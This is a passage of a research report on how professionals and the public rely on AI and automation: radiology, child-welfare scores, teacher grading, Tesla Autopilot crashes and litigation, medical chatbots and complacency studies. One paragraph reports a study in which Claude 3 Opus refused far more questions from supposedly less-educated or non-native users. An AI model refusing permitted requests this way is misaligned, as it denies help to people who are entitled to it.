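Yu and colleagues tried to predict which half of the radiologists would gain more from AI, but years of experience, a specialism in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools all failed to predict it. When they combined all three, the radiologists predicted to gain more gained 0.07, and those predicted to gain less gained 0.09. However, radiologists who were better without AI mostly remained better with it. A test of unaided skill is therefore a fair guide to who will be most accurate with the tool, but it doesn't show who will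 improve with it.

Other medical imaging studies don't strongly support the claim about novices' gains either. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, a 2023 experiment, radiologists had the right diagnosis among their top three in 181 of 240 readings without AI and 188 with an AI assistant. The least experienced radiologists improved the most, but the total gain across all radiologists was seven readings and could be due to chance. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of three-dimensional breast X-rays, found no significant improvement from AI for either junior or senior radiologists.

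AI does not seem to eliminate the gap in accuracy between junior and senior doctors. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* pooled studies of doctors using AI and measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which compares the odds of a positive reading in patients with and without a fracture. After adjusting for the type of image, the ratio for juniors using AI was about a tenth of the ratio for seniors using it. The plausible range is wide, from a sixtieth to a half, and the difference was not significant without the adjustment.

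### Why the studies disagree

Dratsch and colleagues reported how readers performed when the machine was wrong, while Yu and colleagues reported the net effect of good and bad advice. A novice who accepts more of both may have the same net gain as an expert who accepts less of both. The comparison depends heavily on how often the machine is right. For the invented novice and expert, the gains differ by 19 points when the machine is right 80% of the time. If it were right only half the time and they accepted its advice just as readily, the novice's score would fall by 3 points and the expert's by 2.5.

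The studies also separated novices from experts at different levels of experience. In the mammography experiment, moderately experienced readers were only slightly better at rejecting wrong suggestions than people with five months' practice (24.8% against 19.8%). The marked resistance appeared in the group averaging more than 15 years of experience. Yu and colleagues split their radiologists at the median of six years, which put someone with seven years of experience in the same group as someone with 25. If resistance develops late in a career, a split at six years would make it harder to detect.

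The size and direction of the AI's errors also matter. In Yu and colleagues' data, AI probabilities within 20 points of the truth reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average, while those more than 80 points off increased it by 16.8. Probabilities 20 to 40 points too high increased their error by 2.9 points, while those too low by the same amount reduced it by 2.7. This might suggest that a tool that understates risk is safer.

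A mammography study suggests the reverse. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly marked an image as clear. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at those cancers less often and for less time. A reader can examine a false alarm and dismiss it, as the most experienced aneurysm readers did, but when the AI misses a cancer she has no marked spot to check. The chest X-ray result measured distance from a probability rather than cancers caught, and Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a mental mechanism from it. Neither result settles which direction of error is worse in general, and a reader who does well against one tool's typical errors may do badly against another's.

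Medical knowledge also differs from knowledge of the tool, and neither is a single skill. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* simulated breast-imaging decisions in which residents saw risk estimates from a language model, some of them wrong. The wrong estimates did not significantly reduce how often residents chose the correct BI-RADS category, but did significantly reduce how often they chose the right next step for the patient. In 19.4% of the cases where residents had the category right, they still changed the plan to match the faulty estimate. The opposite combination, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in 4.3%.

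A test that scored only the categories would have made these residents look fairly resistant to bad advice. They knew how to grade the image, but the estimate misled them about what to do next, which is the decision that affects the patient. One possible reason is that a category has defined visual criteria that a trainee can check, while a management plan requires weighing risks, and an extra number looks useful for that. The study covers only trainees, so it can't show whether senior doctors separate the two decisions in the same way.

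Language models might also mislead people more than older tools did, because their fluent, confident prose can make answers sound more certain than they should. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises this possibility but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this concern directly.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides a good example outside medicine of professionals resisting a machine's errors. Workers on the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turned hundreds of items of government data on a family into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool estimated a very high risk that the child would be removed from home, it labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close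 it.

Some of the database queries behind the tool wrongly returned zeros, so some families received the wrong score. After the county disclosed the fault, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, could compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. The analysis covers 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool was introduced, and excludes cases that the law required the county to investigate.

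The workers used the tool. They still sent about 45% of reports for investigation, but they chose different ones. Among families who should have had the mandatory label, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%.

The call workers still used their own judgment, however. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. Even when the displayed score for removal from home was more than 12 points too low, they were as likely to send a high-risk family for investigation as when the label was correct. Social workers' later decisions were consistent with these choices. After visiting the families, they opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in the same score band.

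The workers were worse at discounting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families with a mandatory label and 57% of those who should not have had it. Perhaps investigating a family unnecessarily takes less courage than closing a case that the computer has marked as dangerous. Closing such a case also meant going to a supervisor.

A "correct" score is only what the model would have produced from the right data, which can still be wrong. The finding is strongest where the social workers' later decisions confirm it. Many of the faulty scores were also close to the correct ones, so in most cases workers did not face an obvious mistake.

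De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result largely to the conditions of the work, though they could not test this with their data. The workers still heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The lack of an explanation for the score may have helped, because a tidy display of faulty inputs might have discouraged workers from checking the original records.

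Dratsch's radiologists could also see the original mammogram, and they still followed many wrong suggestions. The difference may be that the radiologist and the machine had only the same image, which they interpreted differently, while the hotline worker had a caller's account that the tool had never received. A professional with independent information is more likely to notice a mistake than one who has more experience but only the same information as the tool. Nobody has tested whether call workers hired after the tool was introduced would have caught the same errors.

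### Greek teachers and identical marks

A preregistered experiment with teachers shows that professionals can treat the same mistake differently when they believe an AI made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers, who had about 20 years of experience on average, a pupil's exercise marked 5 out of 10. Half read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an algorithm had. The teachers then gave their own mark.

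The exercise also had two versions. In one, a list showed that four of the pupil's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the mark of 5 was too harsh. In the other, only one answer was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the mark of 5 was too generous.

Teachers given the harsh mark ended up 1.38 marks away from the fair one on average if they believed a colleague had given it, and 1.58 away if they believed an algorithm had. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 marks, the source of the paper's headline figure of 22%, while the unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. With the generous mark, the label made no statistically detectable difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference of half a mark either way.

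The label mattered less than the mark, so most of the error in this experiment had nothing to do with AI. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been 3 marks off. The average teacher was between 1.4 and 1.9 marks off whichever label they saw, even though the list made the fair mark easy to work out.

Teaching experience did not change the effect of the label. The effect was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who rated their own technical skills highly. The last finding is a problem for any employer who plans to put its most technically confident staff in charge of checking an AI. Goulas and colleagues advise caution, though, because the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for their comparison groups.

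The proposed explanation is that a machine that grades harshly looks competent, so teachers hesitate to overrule it. Perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect in the paper's analysis. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because teachers rated ability after they had chosen a mark. The paper also reports that they rated human graders as more able than algorithms in both versions, though the gap was smaller for the harsh mark.

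### What a job title tells a designer

A job title helps establish whether a user hears the caller, examines the patient or reads the original record, and whether she can overrule the system without asking anyone. In Allegheny County, this access and authority probably mattered more than seniority. A title also suggests which parts of the task the user has training for, but training in one part may not prevent errors in another, as with the residents who graded breast images correctly and then chose the wrong plan.

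Years of service are a poor basis for predicting whether an AI tool will improve someone's work. A designer can reasonably expect people in their first months to follow more wrong suggestions than those with 15 years' experience, at least in reading images, but even the veterans will follow many of them. Familiarity with technology is no better as a guide, since neither the radiologists' experience with AI tools nor the teachers' technical confidence was associated with better use of the AI's output.

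Yu and colleagues conclude that hospitals should measure each radiologist's response to a tool on cases that resemble their own patients. The test should include both right and wrong advice, count missed problems and false alarms separately, and score the action taken as well as the diagnosis. It must measure unaided skill and the gain from the tool on different cases, or regression to the mean will make the weakest staff appear to gain the most. A test without time pressure will probably understate how much the same people rely on the tool when they are rushed.

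Such a test needs many cases to measure one person's rate reliably. If a user accepts half of all wrong advice, a test with 12 wrong suggestions, as many as each radiologist saw in the mammography experiment, could easily put her rate anywhere from 22% to 78%. With 100 wrong suggestions, the range narrows to between 40% and 60%, but a tool that errs on 5% of cases needs about 2,000 cases to produce that many. Testers can add errors on purpose, but people who notice that the tool is often wrong will become more wary of it than they would be at work. For most employers, a realistic plan is to estimate the rates for a whole group of users and test further only those whose results differ greatly from the rest.

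## Users without training: drivers, patients and the public

An employer can test and train its staff on a tool and assign checking to those who do it well. A company that sells to the public has little of this control because it does not choose its users, see most of their mistakes or know whether they have read the manual. Kahn and colleagues report that drivers often get an assistance system only because they have replaced their car, and then learn what it does while driving.

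Drivers without training still form an idea of what a system can do, and they have to base it on the product's name, its advertising and their first few trips. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, asked about 2,000 drivers what they thought was safe to do with five driver-assistance systems, based on the systems' names. For Tesla's Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33% thought so for any of the other systems, although one of them, Cadillac's Super Cruise, did allow hands-free driving.

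Good early experiences with a system can mislead even drivers who know the rules. In the weeks before the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried the system. In an email that Kahn and colleagues quote, he admitted that he had missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls, and that this was not a recommended use. They also cite a study in which drivers who started with a more capable system carried their trust over to other, possibly less capable systems.

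A driver's own experience is a poor guide to how often a system needs her to step in. Suppose that it happens on one trip in 200. After 50 trips, 78% of drivers will have had no trouble, and may reasonably conclude that the system does not need them. But if two million cars each make one trip a day, drivers will have to step in 10,000 times a day. The company can see this pattern in its data, but drivers cannot see it from their own trips.

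A software update can also make a driver's understanding of how her car works out of date overnight. The update may come with only written notes, and nobody checks that she has understood them.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot combined cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. SAE International, an engineering body, classes such systems as Level 2 on its scale from 0 to 5, which is separate from EASA's. At this level, the person behind the wheel is still the driver and must watch the road constantly.

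On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit the side of a lorry that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car was travelling at 74 mph where the limit was 65. It went under the trailer, which sheared off the roof, and the driver died. Neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking activated. According to EHS Today's *NTSB*, the driver had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on.

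The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal fault. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB found that the probable causes were the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which resulted from relying too much on the automation. It also found that the system's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance and warnings.

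A very similar crash killed another Tesla driver in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. The NTSB again cited overreliance and a design that permitted it, and also criticised Tesla for not limiting the system to the conditions it was designed for. Tesla intended Autosteer mainly for motorways, where vehicles do not cross the driver's path, but both drivers died when a lorry crossed theirs.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began its own investigation in August 2021, after 11 incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was on. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows.

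| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver apparently switched off Autosteer without meaning to, while cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |
| The car was using a test version of "Full Self-Driving", Tesla's more advanced system | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
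| Autopilot was not fully on, or was irrelevant | 81 | 7 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

The frontal crashes provide the clearest evidence of inattention. In 109 of them, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for at least ten in 19 of those. A car at 70 mph covers more than 150 metres in five seconds. In 82% of the 135 crashes where investigators could reconstruct the driver's reaction, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

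The third group in the table is mode errors. A driver who turned the wheel firmly enough switched off Autosteer, but the car kept its speed, so the driver may have felt as if nothing had changed. NHTSA studied 55 such crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened within five seconds of the driver overriding the steering.

These figures do not show that Autopilot users crash more often than other drivers. The sample contains only crashes, and an inattentive driver in an ordinary car can also hit something that has been visible for five seconds. NHTSA did not have a reliable crash rate either, because Tesla's cars mostly report crashes in which an airbag or a similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record.

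Drivers using Autopilot crashed while satisfying the checks Tesla had built in to make sure they were paying attention, so the checks did not measure attention well enough. NHTSA also tested competitors' systems and concluded that Tesla was an outlier because it combined weak checks with letting drivers use the system very freely. Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to steer and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the competitors' systems let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought Tesla's approach could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

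NHTSA also criticised the name, because "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas competitors used words such as "assist" and "team". NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, which led to foreseeable misuse. Foreseeability is the central issue in the dispute with Tesla. If a company can predict that many customers will misuse a product in a particular way, human factors specialists treat the misuse as a design problem, even if the manual forbids it.

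### The recall and its remedy

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the driver-assistance system's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. It adds that Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to settle the investigation. In the report and since, Tesla has maintained that the driver operates the car, is responsible for its movement, and must keep hands on the wheel and eyes on the road.

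Tesla sent the remedy as a software update, so owners did not have to take their cars anywhere. The update made the visual alerts more prominent and Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. It also added checks when the driver switched Autosteer on, used it away from motorways or approached traffic lights and similar controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose access to Autosteer. The changes depended on the car's hardware.

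Four months later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three main types in updated cars. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. For example, owners could choose whether a single or a double pull on the control activated Autopilot (Insurance Journal, 2024). PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when NHTSA's testers covered the camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings started.

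Twenty crashes among two million cars do not prove that the update failed. NHTSA's summary lists no injuries in the 20, and nobody can say whether crashes had become rarer without knowing how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot. The opt-in feature is a more serious weakness, because the drivers most likely to decline an extra safeguard are probably those who already think they don't need it.

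### Verdicts, appeals and the end of a name

American courts have since divided responsibility between Tesla and its customers. In April 2019 George McGee crashed a Model S into a parked SUV in Key Largo, Florida, while driving at about 62 mph and reportedly looking for a phone he had dropped. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

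The verdict against Tesla was the first by a federal jury on a fatal Autopilot crash, according to The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash*, and the judge refused to overturn it. Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame, that the car had no defect and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

Tesla has appealed to a federal appeals court. In September 2026 the plaintiffs told the court that the jury had enough evidence to find that the driver had a false impression of Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

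Tesla settled a lawsuit over a fatal 2023 collision with a parked fire engine shortly before a jury could hear it (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). Not every crash supports the critics. When a Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

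In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that Tesla's use of the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing was misleading and broke state law. Tesla had also advertised a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Before the ruling, Tesla had already renamed Full Self-Driving Capability to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

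The California DMV gave Tesla 60 days to act on the name "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days. Tesla avoided the suspension by dropping the name from its California marketing, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). In January 2026 it also discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that this steered owners towards the supervised system, which costs $99 a month.

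Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order allowing class actions by Californian customers who say Tesla misled them about self-driving. The judges reasoned that what buyers had seen before buying varied too much, according to World Journal's *特斯拉全自駕集體訴訟 遭上訴法院駁回*, which relays a Reuters report. They did not decide whether the customers' claims were true, and Tesla denies them. The customers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Chiem's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* (2026).

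### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

Drivers who misunderstand Autopilot still have the same car as everyone else, but a chatbot's behaviour also depends on what the user types. An Oxford-led team measured the effects of this dependence in a randomised study of medical advice, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026).

Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three large language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use any source they liked.

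When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in at most 44.2%. The control group named a relevant condition more often than the people who used the models, in 47.0% of cases, and chose the right course of action about equally often.

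In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out some of the relevant information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but only about a third of users included one in their final answer. The models typically suggested a little over two conditions per conversation, most of them wrong, and users had no good way to choose between them.

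Small differences in wording could also substantially change the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in similar terms, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The joint-accuracy formula treats the machine's accuracy as a fixed number, which is reasonable for a triage tool that reads a patient's pulse from a monitor. In a conversation, the user supplies the evidence, so someone who doesn't know which symptoms matter gets worse advice and is also less able to recognise that it is worse. For example, a patient may not think to mention that a headache came on suddenly, which a nurse would ask about.

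The participants were acting out written scenarios, and people who are actually ill may describe their symptoms better or worse. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, the 60-point gap between the models alone and the people using them is a strong reason not to judge a public medical chatbot by its exam results. Bean and colleagues also found that simulations in which another model played the patient did not predict the failures of real people. They recommend testing with real users before release.

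### Differences that an average hides

An average over 1,298 adults can hide large differences between them, such as how much practice younger and older people have. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of American adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over. The survey measured use, not skill, but a product team that relies on feedback from existing users will hear little from older people.

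Some disabilities change the input a system receives. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested 2023 versions of OpenAI's speech-recognition system Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The system invented words or whole sentences in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Long pauses, which are common in aphasia, made this more likely. The rates may have changed since then, but the same mechanism would affect anyone who speaks haltingly.

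The wording around a question can change how a model treats it. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) added short invented biographies to test questions. Claude 3 Opus, a model from that year, refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from supposed users who were less educated and not native speakers of English, compared with 3.6% of questions without a biography. Real users rarely introduce themselves like this, so the experiment shows that a model can react to such cues but not how often it does so in practice.

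Literacy limits what people can do with a correct answer. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, published in December 2024, found that 26% of adults across the participating OECD countries scored at Level 1 or below in literacy. Adults at Level 1 can generally understand short texts and clearly organised lists. If a chatbot answers a question about chest pain in six paragraphs and puts the advice to call an ambulance in the fifth, they may miss it.

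People who are less familiar with computers may also write differently. Gourabathina and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered patients' messages to four language models without changing the medical facts, for instance by adding typing errors, extra spaces, or hesitant or dramatic wording. The models became 7% to 9% more likely to recommend that patients manage the problem themselves. The alterations were artificial, but a patient who types badly on a phone could get the same result and have no way of knowing.

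### Warnings, courses and design

The easiest response to these problems is to warn users, and the evidence that warnings work is poor. Tesla told its drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but the man who died near Williston almost never did. Urging people to be sceptical did not help in the experiments by Peters and Scharlau either. A warning that a system may be wrong applies to every answer it gives, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check.

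Courses in "AI literacy", which teach the public how AI works and where it fails, aim to give people that ability. Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a very short one in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, where 36 high-school students solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, some of them wrong. Students accepted the wrong suggestions about half the time. Those who had first read a text on ChatGPT's limits were no better at rejecting wrong suggestions, and ignored more of the right ones. The study is very small, and a text is much less than a course, but general wariness had the same drawback as in the warning experiments.

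Knowing more about AI may also give people unjustified confidence. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026) asked 246 people to answer 20 logic questions with ChatGPT's help. Participants overestimated their scores by about four points on average, and those with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. This correlation doesn't show that a course would make anyone overconfident. But the finding, like McNeill's missed exits, is a reason not to assume that informed users will supervise themselves.

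The qualification standards that Kahn and colleagues recommend are realistic for employers, some of whom have a legal duty to train staff, but they are much harder to apply to everyone who buys a car or opens a chatbot. Even a good course reaches only the people who take it, and it becomes outdated when the system is updated.

Designers can instead assume that the user has read nothing. A carmaker can stop a feature from working on roads it was not built for, let the driver steer without switching it off, and make safeguards permanent instead of optional. A medical chatbot can ask about the symptoms that matter before it answers, and put the most urgent advice first in one short sentence. None of these measures relies on the user remembering anything, and each addresses a failure that investigators or researchers have observed.

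There is less evidence that such designs work than that warnings don't. NHTSA's comparison of Tesla with its competitors was largely qualitative, and Tesla's recall combined stronger alerts with firmer limits, so even a reliable fall in crashes would not show which of them had helped. Restrictions also have drawbacks. Too many alerts may lead people to switch a system off or look for ways around it, and a chatbot that sent everyone with a headache to hospital would overcrowd waiting rooms.

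A company can find out which version works only by testing the versions on people like its customers, but an ordinary sample may include too few of those most at risk. Among 100 adults who match the OECD average, only about 26 will have low literacy, too few to measure that group's error rate reliably. Online volunteers probably include even fewer, so the company has to seek out people with low literacy.

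## How habit, drill and long use change the user

Even carefully chosen testers are usually new to a system. On her first day with a triage tool, a nurse reads each score with some suspicion. Six months later she may accept most scores at a glance, although neither the tool nor her training has changed. By then she may also be worse at ranking patients without it.

### How checking fades

The change happens in small, reasonable steps. At first the nurse checks every score against the patient's record and finds that nearly all are right. Checking takes time and rarely finds an error, so she begins to check only the scores that surprise her. Then the tool gives a patient a wrong score that looks ordinary, and she misses the error. The patient goes home, gets worse and ends up at another hospital, but nobody tells the nurse, so as far as she knows the tool was right again.

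When a user gets into the habit of checking fewer scores, she finds fewer errors, and this seems to justify the habit. Suppose the tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. If she checks every score carefully, she finds all 50 errors, a rate of 5%. If she checks one score in ten at random, she finds about five. Unless she remembers to divide by the 100 scores she checked and not the 1,000 she saw, the tool will seem to be wrong only 0.5% of the time, which looks like a good reason to check even less.

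Her manager's figures may support the habit too. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a mathematical model of the time that AI saves, treats checking as a search. An AI tool produces a draft that contains a defect with probability *q*. Finding a defect takes *κ* minutes on average, and the time varies at random (it follows an exponential distribution). The chance that a defect is there and the worker has still not found it after *V* minutes is then

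escape rate = *q* × e^(−*V*/*κ*)

A worker who weighs her checking time against the harm from an escaped defect should stop checking when the escape rate falls to a level *q*†. If defects are already rarer than that, she should not check at all. An over-trusting worker follows the same rule but believes that defects are *m* times rarer than they are. When she thinks the escape rate has reached *q*†, the actual rate is *m* times *q*†.

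Suppose a defect takes five minutes to find on average, 30% of drafts contain one, and *q*† is 2%. A worker who knows these figures checks each draft for 13.5 minutes, and 2% of all drafts still go out with a defect. A worker who believes that only 6% of drafts are defective checks for 5.5 minutes, and 10% go out with a defect. She also spends less time on repairs because she finds fewer defects. An employer who measures only minutes per draft will think she is the better worker. The model is based on assumptions, not observations of people at work, but it explains how an office can unintentionally reward the habit.

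### The complacency experiments of 1993

Aviation researchers had worried about complacent pilots since at least 1981. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, presented what they called the first empirical evidence of complacency's effect on performance. In two experiments, 40 people ran a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the gauges and corrected faults. The routine missed some faults, which the participants had to catch.

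*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what was probably the first of these experiments. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For six of the 24 participants, the routine caught 14 faults in every block, and for another six it caught nine. For the remaining 12, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes.

In the first ten minutes, people with a constant routine and people with a changing one did not differ significantly in how many faults they caught that the routine had missed. From the second block on, the changing-routine group caught clearly more. After the fourth block, that group was catching more than 80%, while detection stayed low in the constant-routine group. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off. The constant-routine group then improved but did not catch up with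 the other group.

People whose constant routine missed seven of 16 faults every ten minutes seem to have become about as complacent as people whose routine missed two. The researchers were surprised to find no significant difference, though with six people in each group they could have missed a moderate one. They had predicted that consistency would matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form an opinion of a device when they first meet it and keep that opinion if the device goes on behaving the same way.

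Participants also did not get the feedback that might have changed their minds. The gauge responded at once when they caught a fault, but if they missed one, it simply returned to normal after ten seconds.

People caught failures that the automated routine missed very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Complacency in these experiments therefore depended on how people divided their attention between several jobs. A nurse who checks a tool well on a quiet night may check it badly when she also has to answer the phone.

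The participants in the 1992 report practiced for ten minutes, and the better routine missed one fault in eight, far too many for a real cockpit. The researchers suggested that complacency could limit performance even with automation that is 99% reliable or better, but they did not test this.

### AI assistants and "cognitive surrender"

Many people now consult a chatbot that they know well and usually find helpful. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how closely such people scrutinise its answers. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a limited task but keeps thinking about the problem, as when someone uses a calculator for one step of a sum.

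Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. It gave both kinds of answer confidently, with a short explanation.

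| Experiment | Participants | Right answers without AI | With AI available, AI right | With AI available, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no bonus or feedback | 359 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 3, no bonus or feedback | 212 | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3, bonus and feedback | 238 | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, participants who had the assistant opened it for a little over half of the questions. After opening it, they adopted its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. The 80% overstates how often people abandoned a better answer, because the assistant's wrong answer was the tempting one that they might have given anyway.

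If people who opened the assistant would otherwise have done as well as those without it, a fairer estimate is that they were right about 19% of the time when it misled them, instead of 46%. That means they lost roughly six in ten of the answers they would have got right alone, close to the two thirds in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz.

Participants with the assistant were also more confident than those without it (77 against 65 out of 100), although about half its answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

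Seven questions are probably too few to form a habit, so participants probably brought theirs with them. Those who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not inherently irrational. Assistants are not usually wrong half the time, and nobody told participants in the first experiment that theirs would be.

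The third experiment gave some participants that information. They earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right. They rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for participants without the bonus and feedback. They also accepted its right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%). General warnings tend to make people ignore good advice along with the bad, but these participants got better at telling the two apart. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers the assistant gave when they asked for its help.

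Shaw and Nave always combined the money with the feedback, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The small bonuses in the film quiz, which came without feedback, changed little. That suggests much of the effect in Shaw and Nave's experiment came from the feedback, though the tasks were very different.

In the second experiment, with 485 participants, a 30-second countdown made people less accurate with and without AI, but it did not make them noticeably more willing to follow wrong answers. When the assistant was right, people who used it at least twice answered correctly 71% of the time under the countdown and 80% without it. When the assistant was wrong, they answered correctly 12% of the time under the countdown and 20% without it.

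These experiments each lasted one session. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes his own research on what happens over time. People whose assistant gave them direct answers came to rely on it more than people whose assistant supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made them worse at spotting even obvious errors. His article is a policy argument and gives no figures for the size of the effect. The pattern still matters to employers, because a week-long trial would show the time saved by direct answers but miss the later loss of vigilance.

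### Bainbridge's argument

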